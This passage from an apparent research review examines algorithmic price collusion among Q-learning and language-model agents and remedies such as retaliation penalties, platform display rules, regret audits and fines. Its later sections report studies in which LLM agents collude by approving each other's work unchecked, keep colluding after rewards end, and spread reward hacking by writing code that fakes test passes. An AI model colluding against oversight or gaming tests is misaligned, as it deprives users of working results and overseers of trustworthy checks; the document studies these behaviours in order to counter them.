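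The separate tests of CURB's two components are consistent with retaliation being a cause, but not the only one. A synthetic experience covers only the day of the price cut, when a real rival wouldn't have responded yet either. If the synthetic cut leads to the same next state as a real one, the seller still takes that state's value from its own table. In the two-seller game with permanent punishment, that value is 10, so the seller would value undercutting at $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$, well below the 30 from charging a high price again. If the rival never retaliated, undercutting every day would be worth 40. Synthetic experiences can therefore do little until the penalty has removed retaliation, which would explain why they hardly worked alone.

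The partial success of the penalty alone suggests that prices can stay high without retaliation. In a further test, Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers with only the penalty, at $\lambda = 0.5$, then forced one to cut its price. The other seller didn't respond, and the first soon returned to its old price, although its rival would not have punished it for staying lower. The component test used $\lambda = 0.2$, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both are what one would expect if the sellers had not learned that undercutting had become profitable.

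Two proofs support this explanation. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) shows that Q-learners whose tables start at zero can lock in high prices because they happen never to undercut while exploring. No seller punishes another, and the same process can lock in the competitive price. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that sellers that don't remember past prices can settle only at the Nash equilibrium if they update their estimates for every price they could have charged, not just the one they chose. CURB's synthetic experiences are a limited form of such updating.

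Retaliation can't explain high prices when sellers don't see each other's prices. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomly assigned pricing agents either to keep the same rival or to change rivals regularly. Keeping the same rival raised the profit index by 0.27, averaged over training. It raised the agents' final prices just as much when they couldn't see their rival's price, and so couldn't punish a cut, as it did overall. In such a market, there would be no retaliation to penalise.

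When sellers can observe their rivals, the penalty may also fall on ordinary competition. A seller that always sets its most profitable price, given its rival's price, also cuts its price after its rival does. Arslan and colleagues estimated that such responses make up a third to a half of what a standard test counts as punishment. CURB's check on the direction of the response can't distinguish these responses from punishment, since both are price cuts that follow price cuts. The problem disappears at the competitive price, because neither seller changes its price.

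### Who would use it

In the main experiment, CURB cut each firm's profit by about 31%. Customers gained about 0.31 per potential customer, and the two firms together lost 0.20. A firm that adopted CURB alone might do even worse, but the experiments didn't test this because every seller used CURB.

A regulator could require firms to use CURB. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) suggests that a regulator may want sellers to use only types of learning algorithm that provably lead to competitive prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) discusses a proposal that would let sellers choose their algorithms but require the algorithms to pass an audit of the sellers' pricing data. CURB is an imperfect fit for the first approach because its proof doesn't establish that prices become competitive. It also changes the training process, so a regulator would have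 to inspect each firm's code to confirm its use.

Firms may also abandon Q-learning out of self-interest. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Abada and colleagues in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning and did not collude.

CURB is easier to adopt when whoever trains the agents is also harmed by their collusion. A company that uses one AI system to check another does not want them to cooperate against it, and it controls the rewards for both. CURB would help such a company only if the systems' cooperation depended on retaliation, and Sivachandran and Paleja tested it only on firms in simulated markets.

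### Retaliation that people want to keep

Retaliation also supports cooperation that benefits everyone. Two fishing boats that share a lake may each limit their catch only as long as the other does. If CURB treats a large catch as defection, it penalises each boat for responding to the other's overfishing, which could remove either boat's reason to limit its catch. An agent that can't respond to defection is also easy to exploit, as happened to the agents in the previous section that kept cooperating whatever their partners did.

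Sivachandran and Paleja reply that the designer chooses what counts as defection and can treat harmless departures as cooperation, so the penalty applies only to patterns that hurt third parties. They see this selectivity as an advantage over penalising every response to past behaviour.

The reply works when the harmful and useful kinds of cooperation involve different actions. For example, a designer could penalise two delivery firms for responding to each other's prices, but leave them free to stop sharing warehouse space with a partner that breaks its promises. The designer has to know which patterns harm outsiders, though, and the median rule doesn't provide that information. Prices are difficult even for a well-informed designer, because a retaliatory price cut benefits customers when it happens, and the threat of one harms them only by deterring other cuts.

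## Changing the incentives from outside

CURB works only if whoever trains the sellers' agents cooperates, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to. A marketplace, a government buyer or a competition authority can instead change the market in which the agents learn. This changes the agents' choices, observations or earnings but not how they learn.

### A test for collusion

Anyone who intervenes against collusion needs a way to tell whether it is present. Foxabbott and colleagues defined it for partially observable stochastic games, a general model in which several agents act in a changing environment and each sees only part of it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* restates the definition formally. Let $U^k(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of player $k$ when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. Another joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly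 collusive relative to $\pi$ if, for some group of at least two colluders and a separate group of victims,

$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)\ \text{for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)\ \text{for every victim } i$$

Strong collusion also requires both policies to be Nash equilibria. Neither version mentions messages, secrecy or intent.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two sellers from the earlier sections earn 10 each if they always charge low prices and 30 each under the high-price rule, while the customers' total falls from 60 to 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, so high prices are strongly collusive relative to low ones. But the definition counts customers only if the model includes them as players, though they don't need to take any actions. If the model includes only the two sellers, there are no victims, so no price counts as collusive.

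The strong version would miss most of the overcharging in the simulated markets, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that few of the trained pairs were at an equilibrium. The definition in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* has a similar gap. It compares outsiders' welfare with its level at the Nash equilibrium, but it also requires a simple penal code, which excludes high prices that nobody enforces. The weak version covers all of these cases, but its baseline is hard to set because a market in which sellers have always overcharged has no record of competitive prices.

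Foxabbott and colleagues proved that their three changes to the game reduce collusion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and experiments with independent Q-learners supported the proofs. AI Safety Hub (2023), whose research programme produced the paper, lists more complex games and the cost of interventions as future work. Cost matters because a planner with unlimited money could pay for any outcome it wanted.

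### Choosing which seller customers see

An online marketplace decides which products appear on the page. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show a seller's product to more customers as a reward for cutting its price.

We can estimate the effect of a simple rule of this kind in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market. Suppose the platform shows each customer only the cheaper product, and splits customers evenly if prices are equal. If both sellers charge 1.775, the typical learned price, each earns 0.28 per potential customer. A seller that charges slightly less gets all the customers and earns 0.55. The smallest price cut therefore doubles a seller's profit, whereas the best cut without the rule raises it by only about a tenth. Under the rule, sellers who compete only once will undercut each other almost down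 to cost.

Patient sellers can still keep prices high. A seller that cuts its price doubles its profit for one period, but earns nothing afterwards if its rival responds by pricing at cost forever. Cutting the price then earns less than keeping it high at any discount factor above 1/2, and the agents in the simulations use 0.95.

A rule based on past prices can weaken the threat. For example, the platform could promise to keep showing a seller that cuts its price. The promise would last for a fixed time and hold whatever the rival charges, as long as the seller does not raise its price again. At a discount factor of 0.95, 14 periods of double profit are worth more than sharing the market equally forever. At 0.99, the promise would have to last 69 periods. During that time, customers might not see an even cheaper offer from the rival.

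Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about past prices. Their theory shows that display rules can greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with learning sellers, however, these benefits sometimes required rules that respond to past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules make it harder for sellers to take turns serving the market or to split its profits.

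The rules need little information, but they can leave customers with less choice. In Calvano and colleagues' demand model, having a second product at the same price is worth as much to customers as a price cut of $0.25 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.17. If sellers charge 1.775, hiding one of the two products helps customers only if the price then falls below 1.60. If sellers charge the competitive price of 1.473, the price has to fall below 1.30.

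### Display rules that a platform learns

A platform can also use reinforcement learning to find its display rule. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to a policy and the others respond. The platform sets a rule for its "buy box", the part of the page that promotes particular offers. The sellers' agents adapt their prices to the rule, and the platform's learner adjusts the rule to improve the result for customers.

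A rule written by hand can be simple, but it can fail when costs change. Suppose a platform shows only sellers that charge no more than 1.05. If each product costs 1 to make, a seller gains nothing by asking for more, whatever its rival does. But if costs rise to 1.10, neither seller can afford to qualify, and customers see no offers. Learning the rule is meant to make it less fragile. The learned rules continued to give customers high welfare when sellers behaved differently or had costs outside the range used in training. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on E-Commerce Platforms*, a workshop version of the same work, Mibuari, Brero and colleagues report that the rules prevented collusion without reducing customers' choice, which avoids the loss of 0.17 calculated above.

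The platform has to train its rule against simulated sellers, so it needs a reasonable guess about how real sellers learn. The robustness tests make this less worrying, but they do not cover sellers that deliberately search for weaknesses in the rule after the platform has set it.

### Sealed bids

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review how people have fought cartels and ask which methods could work for AI agents. They cite Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions are especially easy to rig, because bidders can signal their intentions and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In a sealed-bid auction for a government contract, a cartel member can undercut the others and win before they find out.

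Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, tested the lowest-bid rule with learning agents. Each of $n$ firms bids either a fair price $b$ or a collusive price $\alpha b$, where $\alpha$ is above 1. If the firms are equally strong, they receive:

| | All others bid high | All others bid fair |
|---|---|---|
| Bid fair | $b$ | $b/n$ |
| Bid high | $\alpha b/n$ | 0 |

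This is a prisoner's dilemma, but with a stronger temptation than in the two-seller game. Suppose the firms bid high until someone bids fair and then bid fair forever. A firm gains nothing by leaving this arrangement if the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{n-\alpha}{n-1}$$

With a markup of 30%, this threshold is 0.7 for two firms and 0.925 for five, compared with 1/3 for the two sellers. Each additional firm makes the arrangement harder to sustain because it reduces the share a firm gets by bidding high, while a firm that undercuts still takes the whole contract.

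Sadoune and colleagues trained agents with several current multi-agent methods and found that the lowest-bid rule generally resisted tacit coordination. When agents did coordinate on high bids, they relied heavily on self-reinforcing trends. The finding applies to agents that learn in isolation, so it does not extend to firms that agree to rig their bids. The agents also had only two possible bids, so they could not try a small markup that would be less tempting to undercut.

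### What sellers can see

Secrecy can also help in ordinary markets. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which container shipping companies announced future price increases that they were free to abandon. The European Commission made them stop these announcements, which left each company less certain about what the others would do.

A platform could publish prices late, so that a seller who undercuts has longer to profit before its rival responds. In the two-seller game, suppose a seller finds out about a price cut only after $D$ days and then prices low forever. Undercutting earns 4 a day until then and 1 a day afterwards, so the high price survives if

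$$\gamma^D \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

High prices persist under any delay of up to 10 days when $\gamma = 0.9$, and under a delay of 109 days when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Even a long delay in publishing prices may not hide a price cut, because a seller whose rival undercuts it sees its own earnings drop from 3 to 0 that day and can work out why without seeing the published price. Delay is more useful when sales vary so much that a bad day could have other causes.

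Hiding prices can also interfere with learning. Banchio and Mantegazza described a coupling in which agents without memory drift to high prices together. This coupling disappears if each agent learns what its other prices would have earned. Calculating this usually requires knowing the rival's price, so hiding prices to prevent retaliation may encourage coupling. Public procurement has a similar conflict. Sadoune and colleagues note that open records of past bids have helped regulators detect cartels, but firms can use the same records to train bidding agents.

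Idowu and colleagues also suggest disguising agents' identities, changing which agents meet, and bringing in new ones. In Arslan and colleagues' experiment, agents that kept the same rival charged more even when they couldn't see its price, which supports changing partners. New sellers can also help. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. Each of the three then launched a low-cost brand. Calvano and colleagues' agents also overcharged less when there were more of them. But a platform can reshuffle its sellers only if it has enough of them, and a regulator can't easily create a competitor.

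### Testing sellers for regret

A regulator that does not control the market can examine what sellers did in it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* discusses data audits that check a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout, given its rival's actual prices. A learner has no regret if this amount, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

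In the two-seller game, a low price always earns 1 more than a high price on the same day. A seller that prices high every day therefore has a regret of 1 a day, and a seller with a regret of at most 0.05 a day priced high on at most 5% of days. A seller can't justify high prices under this test by citing the risk of retaliation, because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed.

The signal is weaker in Calvano and colleagues' market. If both sellers charge 1.775, each one's regret is only about a tenth of its profit, so the auditor needs a fairly accurate model of demand.

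The auditor also has to know the seller's costs. If a seller convinces the auditor that its product costs 1.35 to make instead of 1, then charging 1.775 looks like the best response to a rival that charges the same price, and the audit finds no regret. An audit that relies on reported costs gives sellers a reason to exaggerate them.

A regulator may not need every seller to pass, since *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a finding that a single participant with a no-regret strategy can break up algorithmic collusion. The paper notes that this and several other remedies act on collusion while it is forming, but a regulator who opens a case after customers complain faces agents that have already learned to charge high prices.

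Another option is to regulate how agents learn. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyses a game in which two firms first choose how often their Q-learning agents try random actions. At every pure equilibrium of this choice, both firms earn more than they would under competition. The paper concludes that competition policy has to constrain the exploration rates firms can choose.

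A regulator could require a minimum exploration rate. In Bertrand and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, no run with an exploration rate of 0.2 ended in cooperation. If the same were true in the pricing game, agents would charge the competitive price 80% of the time and a random price otherwise. Their average price would be 1.52, still well below 1.775. But the regulator would have to inspect every firm's software, and firms could switch to another learning method.

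### Paying learners to change equilibrium

Measuring regret can't detect every harmful equilibrium. Two hunters who both hunt hare have no regret, because either would catch nothing by hunting stag alone. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how a planner can move no-regret learners to a better equilibrium with payments that shrink towards zero on average.

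The planner must know the game and an upper limit on each player's regret, but not the players' learning rules. It chooses a target equilibrium in which no player randomises. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the planner gives a player that takes its target action a small bonus $\alpha$, plus 1 if any other player does not take its own. It gives nothing to a player that takes any other action.

In the stag hunt, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, the designer might give an agent a bonus of 0.2 for hunting stag, plus a further 4 if its partner hunted hare. Hunting stag then earns 4.2 whatever the partner does, while hunting hare earns 3. Both agents learn to hunt stag, and once they do, neither receives the extra 4. The plain bonus in the section on reward changes had to exceed 3, and the designer had to give it in full every round.

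The remaining bonus also has to shrink, and the limit on regret determines how fast. Each time a player departs from the target, it gives up at least $\alpha$. If its total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R(T)$, it can depart in at most about $R(T)/\alpha$ rounds. A smaller bonus therefore saves money but permits more departures, each of which may oblige the planner to compensate the other players. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting

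$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{4nR(T)}{T}}$$

for $n$ players. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for many standard learners, average payments and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. For two players with a regret of exactly $\sqrt{T}$, a million rounds guarantee that the players are at the target at least 91% of the time, with average payments of no more than 18% of the payoff range. (These are worst-case limits, which Zhang and colleagues did not try to make as tight as possible.)

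If a planner knows only that the players will have little regret, no fixed total budget is enough, however large. Once the money runs out, the players could return to their old equilibrium and still have little regret. The temporary bonus described earlier is enough to move stag hunters permanently because they are policy-gradient learners, which stay at the stag equilibrium once they reach it. A planner who knows that the hunters learn this way can stop paying.

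Steering is harder in games with several moves, because the planner sees what the players did but not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues constructed a stag hunt for $n$ players in which the planner can rarely tell that a stag hunter's partners did not hunt stag. The outcomes that reveal this occur only $1/n$ as often as the ordinary ones, so the payment there must exceed $n/2$ to change any player's choice. No fixed limit on payments per round works for every such game. Steering is possible if the limit can grow with the number of rounds $T$, but halving the error then takes 256 times as many rounds.

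Zhang and colleagues also proved that a planner can steer players to a wider range of equilibria, including ones that involve randomising, if it can recommend actions to them. If the planner sees the players' full strategies, it can work out the best equilibrium to target while steering.

The method does little about overcharging. Sellers without regret would already price low in the two-seller game, because a low price always earns more that day. Sellers who keep prices high through the threat of retaliation have a regret of 1 a day, so the guarantee does not cover them. Steering suits groups stuck at an outcome that is bad for their own members, if those members accept money to leave it.

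### Fines and confessions

Besides changes to the market, Idowu and colleagues sort the measures against human cartels into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, and governance. A lower reward is the closest equivalent of a fine for a learning agent. They describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which competing platforms run by Q-learning were penalized for charging more than the market average. The level of collusion fell sharply toward zero as the penalty grew. Two platforms that charge the same high price incur no such penalty, so it may have worked by penalizing any platform that raised its price alone but not one that cut its price.

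Leniency programmes give each cartel member a reason to betray the others by confessing first. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion. But a Q-learning agent that has never made an agreement has nothing to confess, and Idowu and colleagues themselves point out that an agent may have no internal representation of collusion to report.

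Banerjee's "two stage price drop rule" avoids the problem by rewarding a price cut instead of a confession. If a seller cuts its price first and its rivals then cut theirs to punish it, the authority makes up some of the first seller's lost revenue. In the two-seller game with a discount factor of 0.9, a seller does better to undercut a rival that retaliates forever if the authority guarantees the first seller to cut at least 2.9 a day afterward. In theory, both sellers then cut their prices at once and the authority never has to pay.

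Learning agents complicate this. A Q-learner learns the value of the guarantee only by receiving it, so the authority may have to pay for some time. The authority also has to distinguish retaliation from competition. In the two-seller game, if one seller cuts its price, the other would price low even if it were not retaliating. The authority would then owe the first seller 1.9 a day even though the market was working properly. Idowu and colleagues add that agents might learn to take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

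They also worry that a developer could escape sanctions by replacing a banned agent with a slightly altered copy. This is a serious problem if the penalty attaches to the agent's record, but less so for pricing, where an authority can fine the agent's owner. Proving collusion is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Agents trained on the same data, or facing the same change in costs, may move their prices together without colluding, and regulators often lack a record of how competitive agents would have behaved. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) argue that economists should design policy for courts as they are, and that this policy should include settlements and measures to contain collusion when an authority can't tackle it directly.

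### When the planner has its own interests

A marketplace is better placed than a regulator to intervene, since it sees every price and can change its display without a court order. But its operator may not want lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) simulated sellers on a platform whose recommender system decided what customers saw. When the system maximised revenue, it induced sellers to keep their prices relatively high, even those whose only goal was to sell as many units as possible and that would otherwise have charged the lowest price available.

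A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may be tempted to let its sellers' agents overcharge. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, total sales revenue per potential customer is 1.39 at the competitive price of 1.473 and 1.48 at the typical learned price of 1.775. Revenue peaks at a price of about 1.73. The platform would earn 6% more at the learned price than at the competitive one, while customers would lose more than a third of their surplus.

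Coordination that benefits sellers can also benefit customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers' agents chose both prices and advertising bids. They could learn to coordinate on lower bids and lower prices, which left customers better off. When the platform raised the minimum bid, the agents coordinated on even lower bids, and the platform's advertising revenue fell further. A regulator who broke up this coordination because it looked like a cartel could make customers worse off.

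A platform may also gain from low prices if they attract more shoppers. Calvano and colleagues' model excludes this effect because it fixes the number of potential customers. In that market, the platform would need about 6% more potential customers to make up for the revenue it loses at competitive prices. Johnson and colleagues' simulations suggest that well-designed display rules can benefit both customers and the platform. Where such rules would lower prices but reduce the platform's revenue, a regulator would have to require the platform to use them.

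## Agents built on language models

A Q-learning agent starts with a table of numbers and no knowledge of prices, rivals or rules, but a language model has already been trained on text about all three. Most experiments with language-model agents do not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Instead, researchers describe the task in a text prompt and add the results of earlier rounds as more text. In these experiments, a reward is part of that text and affects the model's later choices only if that text changes its output, whereas a Q-learner's reward changes its table at every step.

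Language models acting as sellers can overcharge much as Q-learners do, and they start doing so far sooner. Remedies that work by changing a reward transfer less well to language models.

### Markets of language-model sellers

Fish and colleagues ran an early test in 2024. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they used a simulated market similar to Calvano and colleagues' but replaced the Q-learners with pretrained models that kept plans and notes in ordinary language. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that the GPT-4 sellers soon charged more than the competitive price without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how much they overcharged.

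Both sellers in that market used the same model, but competing shops may buy their software from different companies. Lee therefore put four sellers in the market and varied which models they used. He chose the cheapest current model from each of four companies, without extra training. He prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and gave it the firm's costs, but not how customers respond to prices. In each round, the model received the last 20 rounds of prices and two short notes it had written for itself. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each.

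| Who sets the four prices | Average price | Profit index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Four Claude sellers | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini sellers | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT sellers | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| One seller of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

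Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners reached a profit index of 0.56 with four sellers, so the Claude and Gemini sellers harmed customers more than the Q-learners did, and the DeepSeek sellers harmed them less. Most of the language-model markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds. If prices change hourly, that is little more than a day, compared with roughly a century for the Q-learners, so the objection that learned collusion is too slow to matter does not apply here.

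The GPT sellers' profit index was low because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, not because they competed. Customers were worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers were worse off than under competition. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 Gemini markets. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in these four markets the price stayed there. At that price, 93% of potential customers buy nothing. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Like the Q-learners that stopped exploring, these agents did not discover the more profitable price because they never tried it.

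There was also little sign of punishment. When a rival newly undercut a seller after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. These undercuts include differences of a single cent, so a large cut might provoke a stronger response. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* warns against using ordinary price records to judge whether firms are punishing each other, because prices also move together when each firm maximises its current profit. If punishment is this rare, a penalty on retaliation would seldom apply.

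### Who gains when the models differ

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest profit index, 0.92. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.73, three times as high as when DeepSeek ran all four sellers. Gemini opens at a high price and soon stops lowering it, and its rivals tend to settle near that price. Only the market with one seller of each model came close to competition. With 20 runs per combination, chance could explain most of these differences after allowing for the number of comparisons, but the evidence for the drop in the four-model market is stronger.

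Lee found a clearer pattern in how sellers divided the profit. When they shared a market, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers earned more than Gemini sellers, and all three earned more than GPT sellers. In the markets that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, Gemini sellers kept the market price high, but DeepSeek sellers got most of the benefit because they charged 1.79 on average while Gemini sellers charged 1.85. Under the demand formula, that 0.06 gap brings the cheaper seller about 27% more customers.

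This makes it harder for a regulator to assign blame, because the firm that led prices up gained relatively little and the firm that gained most only followed. The ranking of models will not last, since Lee tested only one prompt and the smallest models available.

Larger models have colluded too. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, much weaker than the agreement on minimum prices, because competition also equalises the prices of identical goods and Anthropic doesn't report how far prices were above cost.

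### Written prohibitions and enforced penalties

A firm can tell a language model not to collude, which it can't do with a Q-table. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a short instruction of this kind. Pairs of patient agents that received it charged about 1.04, 29% below the competitive price. The instruction prevented collusion, but it lowered prices so far that a firm would have a commercial reason to remove it.

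A prohibition had much less effect in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, two firms choose quantities of two products, and each firm can make one product more cheaply than its rival can. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product for which it has the lower cost.

We can calculate what this costs customers from the original version of the game, by Lin and colleagues. For each product, one firm's cost is 40 per unit and its rival's is 50, and the price is 100 minus half the total output. If the firms compete, both make both products and the price is about 63. If they divide the market, the price is 70. Per round, each firm's profit then rises from 1,444 to 1,800, and customers lose 889 in total, more than the firms' combined gain of 711.

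Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written prohibition. In the third, a program checked the public record for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Each firm's prompt stated its current status and the penalties it faced. The models' weights stayed fixed.

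| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The average does not show that models responded to the written prohibition in opposite ways. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok 4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The rule may have had less effect here than in the pricing test partly because compliance is harder to recognise. A seller that must not collude can lower its price, but a firm that concentrates on its cheaper product may see that as ordinary good business.

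The paper's condition for deterrence is

$$p\,S \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the cost of the penalty and $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' game the gain is 356 a round. A fine of 35% of the collusive profit costs 630, so it deters a firm if it follows at least 56% of the time. At the 75% rate, 26% is enough. These numbers assume a firm that calculates, which the models may not have done.

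The penalties lowered the collusion score, but it is less certain that they helped customers. The program checked for specialisation and concentrated output, which the score also measures, so a firm could satisfy both by making a little more of its weaker product without lowering prices much. Profits fell under enforcement, but partly because the firms paid fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

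### Collusion that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono tested whether withdrawing a reward that has led agents to collude stops the collusion. The test used pairs of agents that check each other's work. Each agent examines a piece of code, decides whether it has a bug, and then accepts or rejects its partner's answer. A rule allows acceptance only if the agent has received the complete log of its partner's work. But the log is at least 2,000 characters long and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

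When two agents are supposed to check each other's work, the reward can favour skipping the check. Here, an agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner matches the truth. Because the partner's answer is usually right, approving it without checking usually earns the points. Many pairs that received this reward came to accept each other's summaries routinely, while pairs that never received it never accepted unverified work. Skipping the check benefits both agents but removes the protection of the person relying on it.

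For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 such pairs once both agents had accepted for the second time. He then resumed every history under different conditions, without training the models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
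| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model, but it was a weak test of penalties. Accepting correct work still earned 10 points but now also drew a 10-point penalty, so it netted 0, the same as rejecting it. The penalty therefore removed the advantage of accepting but gave agents little reason to reject unless they expected errors. The risk that a partner would reject their work in return might also have deterred them. A larger penalty might have had more effect.

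The message mattered more than the points for GPT-6-Luna, whose rate fell to 19% when an audit named the violation. The penalties in *Institutional AI* also came with an explanation every round, so neither study isolates the effect of a large, unexplained fine.

### What a change of reward leaves in place

These results suggest that changing only the rewards after deployment may fail for a reason that doesn't apply to Q-learners. A Q-learner that keeps learning overwrites its old estimates as new rewards arrive, but a language model with fixed weights still has the old rewards in its record, along with the reasons it gave for accepting, and a few new lines may not outweigh them. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono limited each agent's record to its last five episodes. After the reward stopped, acceptance declined as the rewarded episodes dropped out of the record, and by the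 fifth episode no agent accepted.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists restrictions that an operator could impose on language-model agents instead of a reward penalty, including cutting off communication channels and shared memory. Deleting only part of the agents' memory is unreliable. Removing past messages ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents but left the collusion rate of DeepSeek agents at 100%. Cahyono's results favour clearing the whole memory, but this also erases anything useful the agents have learned, and collusion can return if its cause remains. When both agents in each DeepSeek pair lost their memory but the reward continued, all 15 pairs were colluding again within five episodes.

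Replacing one agent didn't solve the problem either. Q-learners lose most of their high prices when they meet a new rival, but the remaining language-model agent kept accepting unverified work in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Its new partner never did so while the reward was off. With the reward on, the new pairs often colluded again, and for two of the models they colluded more often than pairs of fresh agents.

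The most successful remedy was to make the rule possible to follow, which required no detection or punishment. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted errors in one agent's work. The other agent, which had been accepting summaries, accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for two models and in 2 of 45 for Gemini.

The agents' behaviour was also milder than the word "collusion" suggests. GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor who asked whether the log had arrived, and they rarely accepted work when their partner admitted it might be wrong. On a different kind of task, just announcing the end of the reward cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

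Cahyono's attempts to extend the test to markets failed. New sellers started near the maximum allowed price, so replacing a colluding seller raised prices. Wiping a pair's memory helps only if the model behaves well without it.

### How cheating spreads through a team

A bad convention can start without a reward, because agents also copy what they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that produced the answer the test expected. The second choice harms the user, who gets code that passes its tests but doesn't work as intended.

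GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Although the agents all had the same weights, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the teams' prompt, which stated that any submission that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their prompt included that sentence. Team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases when it was left out.

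Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, but the cheat also shows them how, which would explain why rejecting cheats gave so little protection. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible stops that violation and may still teach other agents to cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted, and the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Seeing cheats marked as accepted had a more lasting effect. In a separate test, 70% of agents that had seen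 such a cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

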